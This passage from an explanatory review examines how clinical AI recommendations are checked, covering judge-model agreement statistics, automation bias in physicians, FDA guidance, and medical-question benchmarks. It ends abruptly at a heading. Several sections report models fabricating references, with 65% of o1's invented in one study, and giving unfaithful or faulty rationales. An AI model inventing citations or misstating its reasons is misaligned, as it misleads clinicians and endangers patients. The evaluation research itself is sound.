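Wind and colleagues combined models in groups of three to answer medical questions. All three models chose the same wrong option in 5.9% of questions, so a clinician who trusted unanimous answers would have accepted those errors. Taking a vote was no more accurate than using the best model in the group alone.

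Agreement is even weaker evidence of sound reasoning if the models have seen each other's answers. Shang and colleagues had three older models exchange their answers and reasons on questions from the US medical licensing exam. After two rounds, all three agreed on 83% of the questions, up from 51%. Each model's accuracy also improved, so the exchange was useful, but their final answers were no longer independent.

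Two models trained on the same textbooks could both apply the fixed D-dimer cut-off to the 62-year-old and recommend the scan. Disagreement would be more informative. If the second model recommended against the scan because the patient's D-dimer of 580 is below the age-adjusted cut-off of 620, the clinician would know which rule to look up.

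## How reliable are the programs and clinicians that do the checking?

Almost every check on a clinical system ends with a program or a person deciding whether something is right, and both make mistakes. Researchers measure how often a judge model is wrong by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. They test clinicians by giving them advice that contains known errors and recording how often the clinicians follow it.

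### When 90% agreement means little

Suppose an expert and a judge model each grade the same 100 recommendations. Each passes 90 and fails 10, but they do not always pick the same ones:

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and the expert agreed on 90 of the 100 recommendations, but the judge passed half of those the expert failed. Agreement is high mainly because most of the recommendations are good, and two graders who pass nearly everything will usually agree.

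Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two graders decided independently, they would both pass 81% of the recommendations (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A judge that passed all 100 recommendations would also agree with the expert 90% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

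Kappa depends on how common faults are. If both graders passed half of the recommendations, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. A low kappa may therefore be partly due to a set having few faults, so the full table is worth publishing too.

### An audit of 21 judge models

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models from nine companies in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgements. For each judgement, a model picked the better of two answers to a general question. The researchers compared these verdicts with experts' preferences on one set of questions, MT-Bench, and with labels for which answer was objectively correct on another, JudgeBench.

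Five of the judges show the range of results:

| Judge | Agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.083 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.192 |

On MT-Bench, every judge's agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points above its kappa. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance can explain only a small part of it. They put chance agreement at about one third because MT-Bench has three possible labels (first answer better, second answer better, tie). At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but they report 0.48.

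This is probably because the two figures cover different items. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. With chance agreement at one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to agreement on about 65% of all pairs. The judges may therefore have had most trouble on MT-Bench recognising when two answers were equally good.

JudgeBench is closer to clinical checking because its labels record whether an answer is correct. Kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 across judges, so the choice of judge mattered a great deal. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A hospital cannot rely on a judge's rank on one public benchmark and would need to test the judge on the kind of output it will grade.

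Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or second. To measure it, the researchers showed each pair in both orders and calculated how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. Qwen 3 8B's score of 0.192 means that it favoured one position about 69% of the time. Its judgments were also almost perfectly repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, so asking it the same question again would not have exposed the bias.

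The audit used general questions, not clinical ones, and the judges chose between two answers rather than checking one claim against a guideline. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning in seven of the judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which might have done better with it on. Newer GPT and Claude models have since come out. For these reasons, the audit's method is more useful to a hospital than its ranking of the judges.

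### Asking the judge yes-or-no questions

Asking a judge narrower questions can make it more reliable. A prompt such as "rate the soundness of this reasoning from 1 to 5" doesn't define soundness or the difference between a 3 and a 4. CheckEval, a method by Lee and colleagues, replaces such ratings with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Jiang and colleagues report that CheckEval raised average agreement across twelve judge models by 0.45 and made scores less variable, while the scores still correlated strongly with human judgement.

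They add that the 0.45 is a gain in raw agreement. Changing the format raises raw agreement by itself, because two judges who answer at random will agree 20% of the time on a five-point scale and 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question. Some of the improvement could therefore have appeared even if the judges had become no better at grading.

A checklist for the chest-pain rationale might include whether it gives the patient's age, compares the D-dimer with a cut-off for that age, and considers a diagnosis other than embolism. The original rationale would fail all three checks. But a rationale containing the statement "at age 62, the D-dimer of 580 is above the cut-off of 620" would pass the first two, even though 580 is below 620. The checklist also has to include whether the comparison is correct.

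Jiang and colleagues tested models on ExpertLongBench, a set of expert writing tasks that includes medicine, and found that their answers covered more than two thirds of the checklist items on average. Yet the best model scored only 33.4 out of 100 overall, and coverage was only weakly related to accuracy.

Giving every item equal weight can also hide serious omissions. Jiang and colleagues describe a study by Ismail and colleagues in which clinicians wrote 184 weighted criteria for five difficult scenarios. Leading models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety. Five scenarios are too few to estimate a general failure rate, but they show why scoring should penalize a missed emergency more than an omitted courtesy.

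### Correlation with experts

MedThink-Bench contains 500 medical questions with step-by-step rationales written by experts. Its judge model checks how many of the important steps in the expert's rationale appear in another model's answer. Jiang and colleagues report that the judge's scores correlate strongly with clinicians' scores, but they consider this promising rather than settled, because scores can correlate without agreeing.

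For example, suppose experts score four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and a judge scores them 4, 6, 8 and 10. The correlation is perfect, although the judge scores every answer two points too high. If the pass mark is 7, the judge will pass the third answer, which the experts would fail. Such a judge could rank several models correctly, but a clinician could not trust it to pass or fail a recommendation for one patient.

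The method also needs an expert's rationale for each question, which a benchmark can provide but a hospital will not have for a patient who has just arrived.

### What a flag is worth

A hospital that uses a judge model to screen recommendations needs to know its sensitivity, the share of faulty outputs that it flags, and its specificity, the share of sound outputs that it passes. Suppose a system produces 1,000 recommendations, 5% of which are faulty, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%:

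| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Passed | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the judge's 135 flags, about 30%, point to a real fault, and the rest are false alarms. The judge is still useful, because a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 5% to about 1.2% (10 of the 865 outputs that pass).

The same judge would look very different on a better or worse system:

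| Faulty outputs | Flags that are real | Passed outputs that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 67% | 5.3% |

Raw agreement would be a poor way to choose this judge. The judge gives the right verdict on 895 of the 1,000 outputs, whereas a program that passed every output would be right on 950 and find no faults.

The calculation assumes that the judge finds every kind of fault equally well, which is unlikely. In Li and colleagues' study of long patient records, the verifier detected planted errors much more easily than naturally occurring ones.

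Sensitivity also takes a lot of expert time to measure. A hospital that investigates only flagged outputs won't learn what the judge missed, so experts would have to check a sample of passed outputs as well. With a fault rate of 1.2%, a random sample of 100 would contain only about one fault. They would need to check many hundreds to get a useful estimate.

### What regulators expect of clinicians

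FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued on January 29, explains which decision-support software escapes regulation as a medical device. It must meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as test results, clinical studies and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
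- It enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails a criterion may be subject to FDA's device requirements, but failing does not make it illegal. FDA does not intend to enforce those requirements in some cases, such as when software gives a single recommendation, only one option is clinically appropriate, and the software otherwise meets the criteria.

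FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what information the software uses and how they developed and tested it. It also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing data. Developers may choose another way to make independent review possible.

One example in the guidance is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the clinician has enough time to review its advice. The program still counts as a device because the clinician cannot see which information it took from the record, whether the training cases resemble the patient, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

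That last requirement is difficult for a language model to meet. It can easily write a list of influential variables, but the experiments with hints and removed evidence give reason to doubt that the list would be accurate.

FDA also does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. It warns that automation bias increases in urgent situations and can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the software gave no prompt (an error of omission).

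Another example in the guidance is software that uses ECG reports and blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. The FDA classifies it as a device, partly because the decision is time-critical. The chest-pain system would probably be a device too, since a suspected embolism also needs a prompt decision.

The fourth criterion concerns what the software enables clinicians to do, not how well they do it. FDA says some developers may need usability testing, but it sets no minimum share of errors that clinicians must catch.

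The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes much medical AI. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk rules will now start on December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, with the later date intended for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Physicians who followed a wrong classification

Both approaches assume that clinicians can recognise bad advice. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The physicians read that an AI had classified each patient as highly or less sensitive to a new drug. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

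The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct answer, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

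| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians were more likely to give the drug to patients labelled highly sensitive, and thought it worked better for them. As a result, in the first experiment they withheld the drug from many patients who would have benefited. Neither the physicians' view of the AI's reliability nor their general attitude to AI detectably affected how often they gave the drug.

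Following the labels also limited what the physicians could learn. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, which left only about three untreated, too few to estimate how many would have recovered anyway. But the physicians could have noticed that treated patients recovered equally often in both groups.

The physicians in the second experiment greatly overrated a useless drug, but people often do this when most patients recover without treatment. The experiment had no group without AI labels, so it does not show how much of the overrating the AI caused. The clearest sign of the AI's influence is the 20-point difference between the two groups.

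Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. Participants reported their own professions and had no medical history or prior knowledge to check the labels against. Nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests, so relying on it may have been reasonable at first. A doctor deciding whether to scan the 62-year-old would know much more. Still, the experiments give us reason not to assume that clinicians will discover a system's errors just by seeing what happens to their patients.

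### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Experts can also follow wrong advice in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

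| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The figures do not measure how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions, because the correct ones may have raised their scores. A real product might also be wrong less often, or on different kinds of image.

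Not every study finds that incorrect AI assistance misleads clinicians. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes research in which it did not. Differences in the tasks and in how the advice was presented may explain the conflicting results, and a run of ten correct suggestions could easily make people less careful.

Measured over-reliance also depends on the labels used as the answer key. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) examined how often people accepted an AI's wrong reading of a medical image. The rate was 15.6% with the original labels and 11.4% after the researchers excluded 23 ambiguous images. An independent panel of radiologists also regraded the images and found at least doubtful signs of disease in 19 that the original labels treated as normal. A participant who noticed those signs would have been marked wrong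 under the original labels.

When the panel's grades were used as the standard, every remaining case of over-reliance was a person agreeing with the AI that an abnormal image was normal. Missing a disease is more worrying in practice than a false alarm because it may not lead to another look, as a false alarm often does.

### Satisfied readers and made-up references

Physicians' ratings are another common check, but they may not reflect whether an answer's sources are real. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five hospital physicians submitted 50 real clinical dilemmas. For the first 25, the physicians questioned GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence themselves. For the other 25, they received one answer from each model and one from a human researcher, without knowing which was which. All three AI systems now have newer versions.

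The physicians rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the median for the models' answers was 4 in both stages. The researchers separately looked up the references and found that 65% of o1's did not exist, whereas OpenEvidence had made up none. The physicians were nevertheless no more satisfied with OpenEvidence. Across all the models' answers, ratings correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the quality of the references.

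Of the 1,344 references in the models' answers, 298 did not exist, and about 287 of those came from o1. A physician who tried to find three of o1's references would probably have noticed the fabrication.

Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest automation bias as an explanation. A simpler explanation is that the physicians did not open the references, because their task was to rate the answers, not verify them. In the second stage they also did not know which answers came from a machine. They gave the human researcher's answers higher scores for reliability, new information and clarity, although the overall scores did not differ significantly. They may therefore have noticed some differences in quality but missed the problem with the references.

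The study included only five physicians at one hospital and did not measure whether the medical advice was correct. An answer with invented references may still recommend the right treatment. But the study does show that a high satisfaction score is poor evidence that anyone has checked the sources.

### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

An explanation can help a clinician detect errors only if wrong recommendations tend to come with worse explanations than right ones. Suppose 90% of a system's recommendations are right. If 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones have a convincing explanation, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. A convincing explanation then raises the probability that a recommendation is right from 90% to only 91%.

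Comparing the recommendation with a guideline could be far more informative. Suppose the guideline supports 90% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and the guideline's support raises the probability that the recommendation is right to 96%. These invented numbers illustrate why a link to a source may help only if the clinician opens it.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In research that MIT describes, clinicians did best when they saw only the model's prediction, with no explanation. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a principal investigator at MIT, warns that explanations can contribute to automation bias. A reader might reasonably take a detailed explanation as a sign that the system has considered the case carefully.

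Independent information about the patient seems more promising. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, contextual information about the patient, or both. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. The experiment did not test error detection, but it fits the idea that a clinician needs something to compare with the AI's output. For the chest-pain recommendation, that could be the patient's age, the Wells score and the local guideline on one screen.

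Warnings can help too, and their wording matters. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 175 university students imagined they were clinicians and classified tissue samples with help from an AI. The researchers told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told another that it was correct 80% of the time, and gave a third no information. The two statements mean the same thing, but emphasising the errors did more to stop participants from following wrong suggestions.

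In a second experiment, a more general warning also made participants less likely to pick up the AI's bias. In a third, a warning gave some protection, but participants with AI support still made more errors than those without it. The participants in the first experiment were students judging the colours of cells, so the size of the benefit for physicians is unknown.

Many clinicians may need a general warning that AI can be biased. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a trial in which clinicians judged the likely cause of acute respiratory failure from short descriptions of hospital patients, with laboratory results and chest X-rays. Two thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. With this warning, they would at least know that such errors occur, but they would still have to work out which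 recommendations were wrong.

### The time a full check takes

The pharmacists in Ryan and colleagues' study took an average of 18 minutes to check one response. At that rate, checking 1,000 recommendations would take 300 hours. Checking only the 135 that the judge model flagged in the screening example would take about 40 hours but would miss the 10 faulty recommendations that the model did not flag.

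The answers in Ben Shitrit and colleagues' study, including those by the human researcher, cited about ten works each. Checking each work for two minutes, which is hardly enough time to find a paper and read the relevant passage, would take about 20 minutes per answer. A clinician who checks every reference could therefore lose any time the system saved by searching the literature.

A clinician can save time by checking only the step the decision depends on. In the chest-pain case, this means comparing the D-dimer with the local guideline's cut-off for a 62-year-old, which should take a minute or two. But a clinician who has forgotten about age adjustment may not realise that this step needs checking. The software could make the omission easier to notice by showing the cut-off and its conditions next to the result. The FDA similarly recommends putting the information most relevant to the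 decision first, with further detail available, to avoid overloading clinicians.

Ben Shitrit and colleagues propose that a program verify the citations, while the clinician checks whether the recommendation suits the patient and records having done so. This division seems sensible because programs are well suited to finding out whether a paper exists. The record is a less convincing safeguard, because a busy clinician can tick a box without reading the output.

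Adding a judge model may also change how carefully clinicians read. Suppose they would catch 25 of the 50 faulty recommendations in the screening example on their own. With the judge, they might review only the flagged recommendations, which include 40 of the faulty ones. If they correct 90% of those 40, they will catch 36. But if the many false alarms lead them to dismiss half of the 40, they will catch only 20, fewer than without the judge. A hospital therefore needs to test the judge and the clinicians together, with known faults among both the flagged and the passed recommendations.

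## If recommendations prove right, must the reasoning be checked?

Checking a system's reasoning is slow, and the checkers make mistakes, so a hospital might prefer to count how often the system's recommendations turn out right. If the chest-pain system recommends scans for the right patients, its reasoning may not seem to matter.

A single correct recommendation can be luck, however. Suppose the 62-year-old's scan shows a clot. The recommendation was right, but the system used the wrong cut-off for the patient's age. In the ADJUST-PE study, Righini and colleagues (2014) did not scan or treat patients whose D-dimer was above 500 µg/L but below the age-adjusted cut-off, unless embolism was already likely. Only one of the 331 patients left unscanned and untreated on this basis had a clot in the next three months. Using the system's cut-off would send hundreds of similar patients for unnecessary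 scans.

The study also supports the opposing view. Doctors trust the age-adjusted rule largely because researchers followed patients and counted clots, so the guideline used to identify the faulty step is itself based on measured outcomes.

### The case for relying on performance

Alex London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine should accept an opaque system if researchers have shown that it is accurate at a defined task, just as it accepts drugs whose mechanisms are not understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is uncertain. Theories of disease are often incomplete or wrong, so insisting on an explanation can mean choosing a plausible explanation over a better result.

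A trial of heart drugs shows that plausible reasoning can lead to harmful treatment. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of higher risk, so doctors gave patients drugs that suppressed the extra beats. An expert panel would probably have approved this reasoning before the trial. Echt and colleagues (1991) reported that 63 of 755 patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

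The comparison with drugs has limits. A developer can change a language model at any time, whereas lithium will be the same substance next year. Doctors can also ask a language model almost anything, while they prescribe a drug for particular conditions. London's argument therefore works best for a fixed system with a narrow task.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ground the argument in reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, people can trust their eyesight without knowing how the retina works. For an algorithm, the evidence of reliability includes technical testing and validation, robustness to changed conditions, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán and Jongsma add that even when a doctor is justified in believing the output,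 what the doctor should do also depends on the patient's values and interests.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a more practical case in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*. They discuss heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. A bright patch on the heat map of a chest X-ray shows which area mattered, but not what the model detected there. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume it was the feature a doctor would have used. The researchers accept that explanations can help developers find faults in a model as a whole, but they prefer thorough validation for decisions about individual patients.

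Validation has to measure more than the system's accuracy. Greengrass notes that in randomised studies, giving physicians a capable model did not necessarily improve their decisions. A hospital that relies on performance therefore also needs to measure what clinicians do with the system and what happens to their patients.

### Unusual patients

Good average performance can hide failures in small groups. Suppose a hospital tests a system on 10,000 past patients, and one in 1,000 has a condition that changes the correct advice. The test includes about ten such patients. If the system gets all ten wrong, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

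Looking at those ten separately helps only a little. If the system gets all ten right, its true error rate in the group could still be as high as 26%, because:

(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

The hospital would need about 300 such patients to show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1%, and it would have to search the records of about 300,000 patients to find them. A clinician who could see that the system ignores the condition would not have to wait for this search.

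The difficulty also affects reliabilism. The chest-pain system may be right for 92% of all patients but almost always wrong to recommend a scan when the D-dimer lies between 500 and the age-adjusted cut-off. Both rates describe the reliability of the process that produced this recommendation. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between them the generality problem. The narrower rate is the useful one here, but to choose it, a checker has to know that age affects D-dimer, which is medical knowledge about the reasons for the recommendation.

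People who would judge a system by its performance can answer that reasoning is also least dependable for unusual patients, because trials often exclude these patients and guidelines may not mention them. A clinician may have only a plausible guess to compare with the system's advice.

### Grounds for contesting advice

Suppose the system advises against a scan and a patient disagrees. If the doctor says only that the system is right 92% of the time, the patient can object only by claiming to be among the other 8%. It is more useful to say that the patient's D-dimer is below the cut-off for their age, because the patient can reply that the symptoms began three weeks ago, and the doctor can consider whether that weakens the test.

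If the stated reason is unfaithful, however, the patient may rebut it without touching the real one.

Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue that to contest a system's advice, patients need information about its use of their data, its possible biases, its performance, and how it shares the work with clinicians. Most of this information comes from documents and tests rather than from a rationale for the individual patient. The right to contest advice therefore partly supports publishing performance figures, broken down by type of patient.

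### A model that treated asthma as protective

The best-known argument for inspecting a model's reasoning comes from a 1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) reports that a neural network predicted deaths best, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

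Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals often sent patients with both straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their death rate below the average. The rule accurately described the records, but using it to send patients home would have been dangerous. The project's researchers decided against using the neural network on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, or others that nobody had noticed.

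An accuracy test on past records would have missed the problem. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die under intensive care, but 15% would die at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk of death is accurate on past patients, including those at other hospitals with the same practice. If doctors rely on it to send these patients home, deaths among them triple. Measuring outcomes once the model is in use would reveal the error, but only after patients had died.

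In 2015, Caruana and colleagues showed that a model could be accurate and still open to inspection. Theirs adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and from selected pairs of features:

log-odds of death = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + … + contributions from pairs

A doctor can view each factor's contribution to the model's prediction as a graph, and a developer can change or remove the contribution from asthma. On 14,199 patients, the model did slightly better than a random forest, a common opaque method (AUROC 0.858 compared with 0.846).

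The doctors in this case read the rules and terms that produced the predictions. A language model's rationale does not provide these, so the case is a strong argument for interpretable models but a weaker one for reading generated rationales.

### The Epic sepsis model

Researchers found a different failure by measuring outcomes. Epic, which sells electronic record systems, included in its software a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, though Epic had not published its details. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine.

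The AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold the researchers tested, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Epic objected that the study had not accounted for the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model.

Wong and colleagues did not need to inspect the model's reasons. Doing so might not have helped, because a list of sensible signs of infection would look convincing whether the AUROC was 0.63 or 0.83.

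Outcome data can even suggest what a model relies on. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the Epic model at different stages of a patient's stay. Its AUROC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole stay, but 0.53, close to guessing, for only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have depended heavily on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and a warning at that point is of little use even if it is correct.

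Neither method could have replaced the other. The asthma error did not show up in the model's accuracy on past records, but anyone with medical training could recognise it once they saw the rule. The sepsis model's weakness became clear only when somebody counted how often its predictions were right.

### Replacing the right answer

A third approach is to change a question so that a familiar answer no longer works. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer to 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions, writing a chain of thought each time.

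| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Developers have since released newer models in all of these families. The paper's text assigns the drops in score to Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o differently, but the figures above match the scores before and after the change, and The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* gives the same figures. The published confidence intervals seem to have been calculated from 74 questions instead of 68, so they are only a rough guide. DeepSeek-R1's drop amounts to six questions.

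Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a question should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. A large drop in performance would then suggest that the model was matching patterns from its training data.

### Did the change make the questions harder?

The altered questions are probably harder than the originals, because the test-taker has to recognise that every remaining option is wrong instead of just picking the best one. Suppose a doctor picks the right option 90% of the time when it is there, and has a 90% chance of correctly rejecting each wrong option. If those judgements are independent, the doctor will reject all three wrong options only 73% of the time (0.9³). The score then falls by 17 percentage points, even though the doctor's reasoning hasn't changed.

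Research on exam design supports this. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative*, a mathematical analysis, finds that such questions are harder than ordinary ones with the same content, as do nearly all published experiments. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* warns against using the option in questions that call for judgement. For example, a doctor may know that reassurance is the best next step, but still find a follow-up visit acceptable when reassurance has been removed from the list. The clinician's review should have removed the worst of these questions, although another clinician might have kept a different set of 68.

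Bedi and colleagues did not test physicians. If good physicians also lost 20 points, a similar drop in a model's score would be weak evidence of pattern matching.

Harder questions do not easily explain the differences between models, though. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each got 63 of the original questions right, but DeepSeek-R1 lost 6 on the altered version and Gemini lost 23. The original scores did not show this difference, which could come from reasoning or may just reflect a greater reluctance by Gemini to choose "none".

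A better test would make the questions easier for someone who understands them. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) comes closer. It withheld the images from medical image questions and replaced wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. The replacements should help anyone who can rule out absurd answers, but accuracy fell for every model. The models had apparently been guessing from familiar combinations of questions and options. Replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" raised accuracy by 5 to 8 points. Because the images were withheld, these results do not show how the models answer questions that contain all the information they need.

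### Repeats with newer models

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the replacement test with 17 models on three sets of medical questions. The hardest set came from published clinical cases that ask what the doctor should do next. Given three wrong options and "None of the Above", GPT-5.2 chose "none" about 50% of the time and GPT-4o about 30%; random guessing would give 25%. OpenAI has since replaced both models. Asking for a chain of thought raised the average score across all models by 2.4 points on these cases and 8.5 points on the easiest set.

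The wording of the option had a large effect. When Guo and colleagues replaced "None of the Above" with "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose it only 25% of the time, and with "I need assistance", 20%. They treat all three as safe ways to avoid a wrong answer, and suspect that training models to please users makes them reluctant to withhold an answer. But "I don't know" is not an obvious choice for a model that has ruled out every option. The differences suggest that these scores partly measure how readily a model chooses a particular phrase, which also makes the drops that Bedi and colleagues reported harder to interpret as failures of reasoning.

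Guo and colleagues define the humility deficit as the gap between a model's accuracy on the original questions and its rate of choosing "none", and report that this gap generally grows with model size. In their discussion, they say GPT-5.2 had the lowest abstention rate of all the models, which conflicts with their result that it chose "none" more often than GPT-4o.

The newest repeat is *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models and model configurations on 2,382 questions. Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23. Qwen3.8-27B fell from 78.6% to 68.4%, Gemma4-31B from 82.3% to 65.9%, and the medical model Baichuan-M3-235B from 72.1% to 51.1%. The models had to answer without written reasoning, and the study included no GPT, Claude or Gemini models. It shows that the effect persists in 2026 models, but not how large it is in the strongest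 ones when they can reason before answering.

A warning does not remove the problem either. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) warned models that there might be no valid option and that a wrong choice would lose a point, but they still chose an invalid option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases.

*From Small to Large* (2026) removed the answer options from 2,576 medical questions, and the mean accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Blind guessing explains only a little of this drop. If the models guessed among four options whenever they did not know the answer, they must have known about 76% of the answers to score 82.3%. The other 25 points or so could come from ruling out options, recognizing the answer on sight, or stricter marking of free text. A clinical system usually has to answer without a list of options, so the lower score is probably closer to what a hospital should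 expect from these models.

All these experiments measure answers, although researchers use them to draw conclusions about reasoning. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) directly examines the reasons models gave for their answers on the Spanish exam for medical specialist training. Qwen3-8B gave a faulty reason for rejecting another option in 38% of its correct answers, and Gemma-3-27B did so in 13%. The models were no less confident in these answers than in those with sound reasons. Such mistakes don't affect the exam score, but they could matter for a patient who has the rejected condition.

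Those are small open models. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* found that GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, usually gave good reasons for its correct answers on an orthopaedic exam. However, a third of its references were invented or misrepresented. If stronger models usually give good reasons for their correct answers, checking every rationale will find fewer problems, and the case for relying on performance improves.

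### New but correct hypotheses

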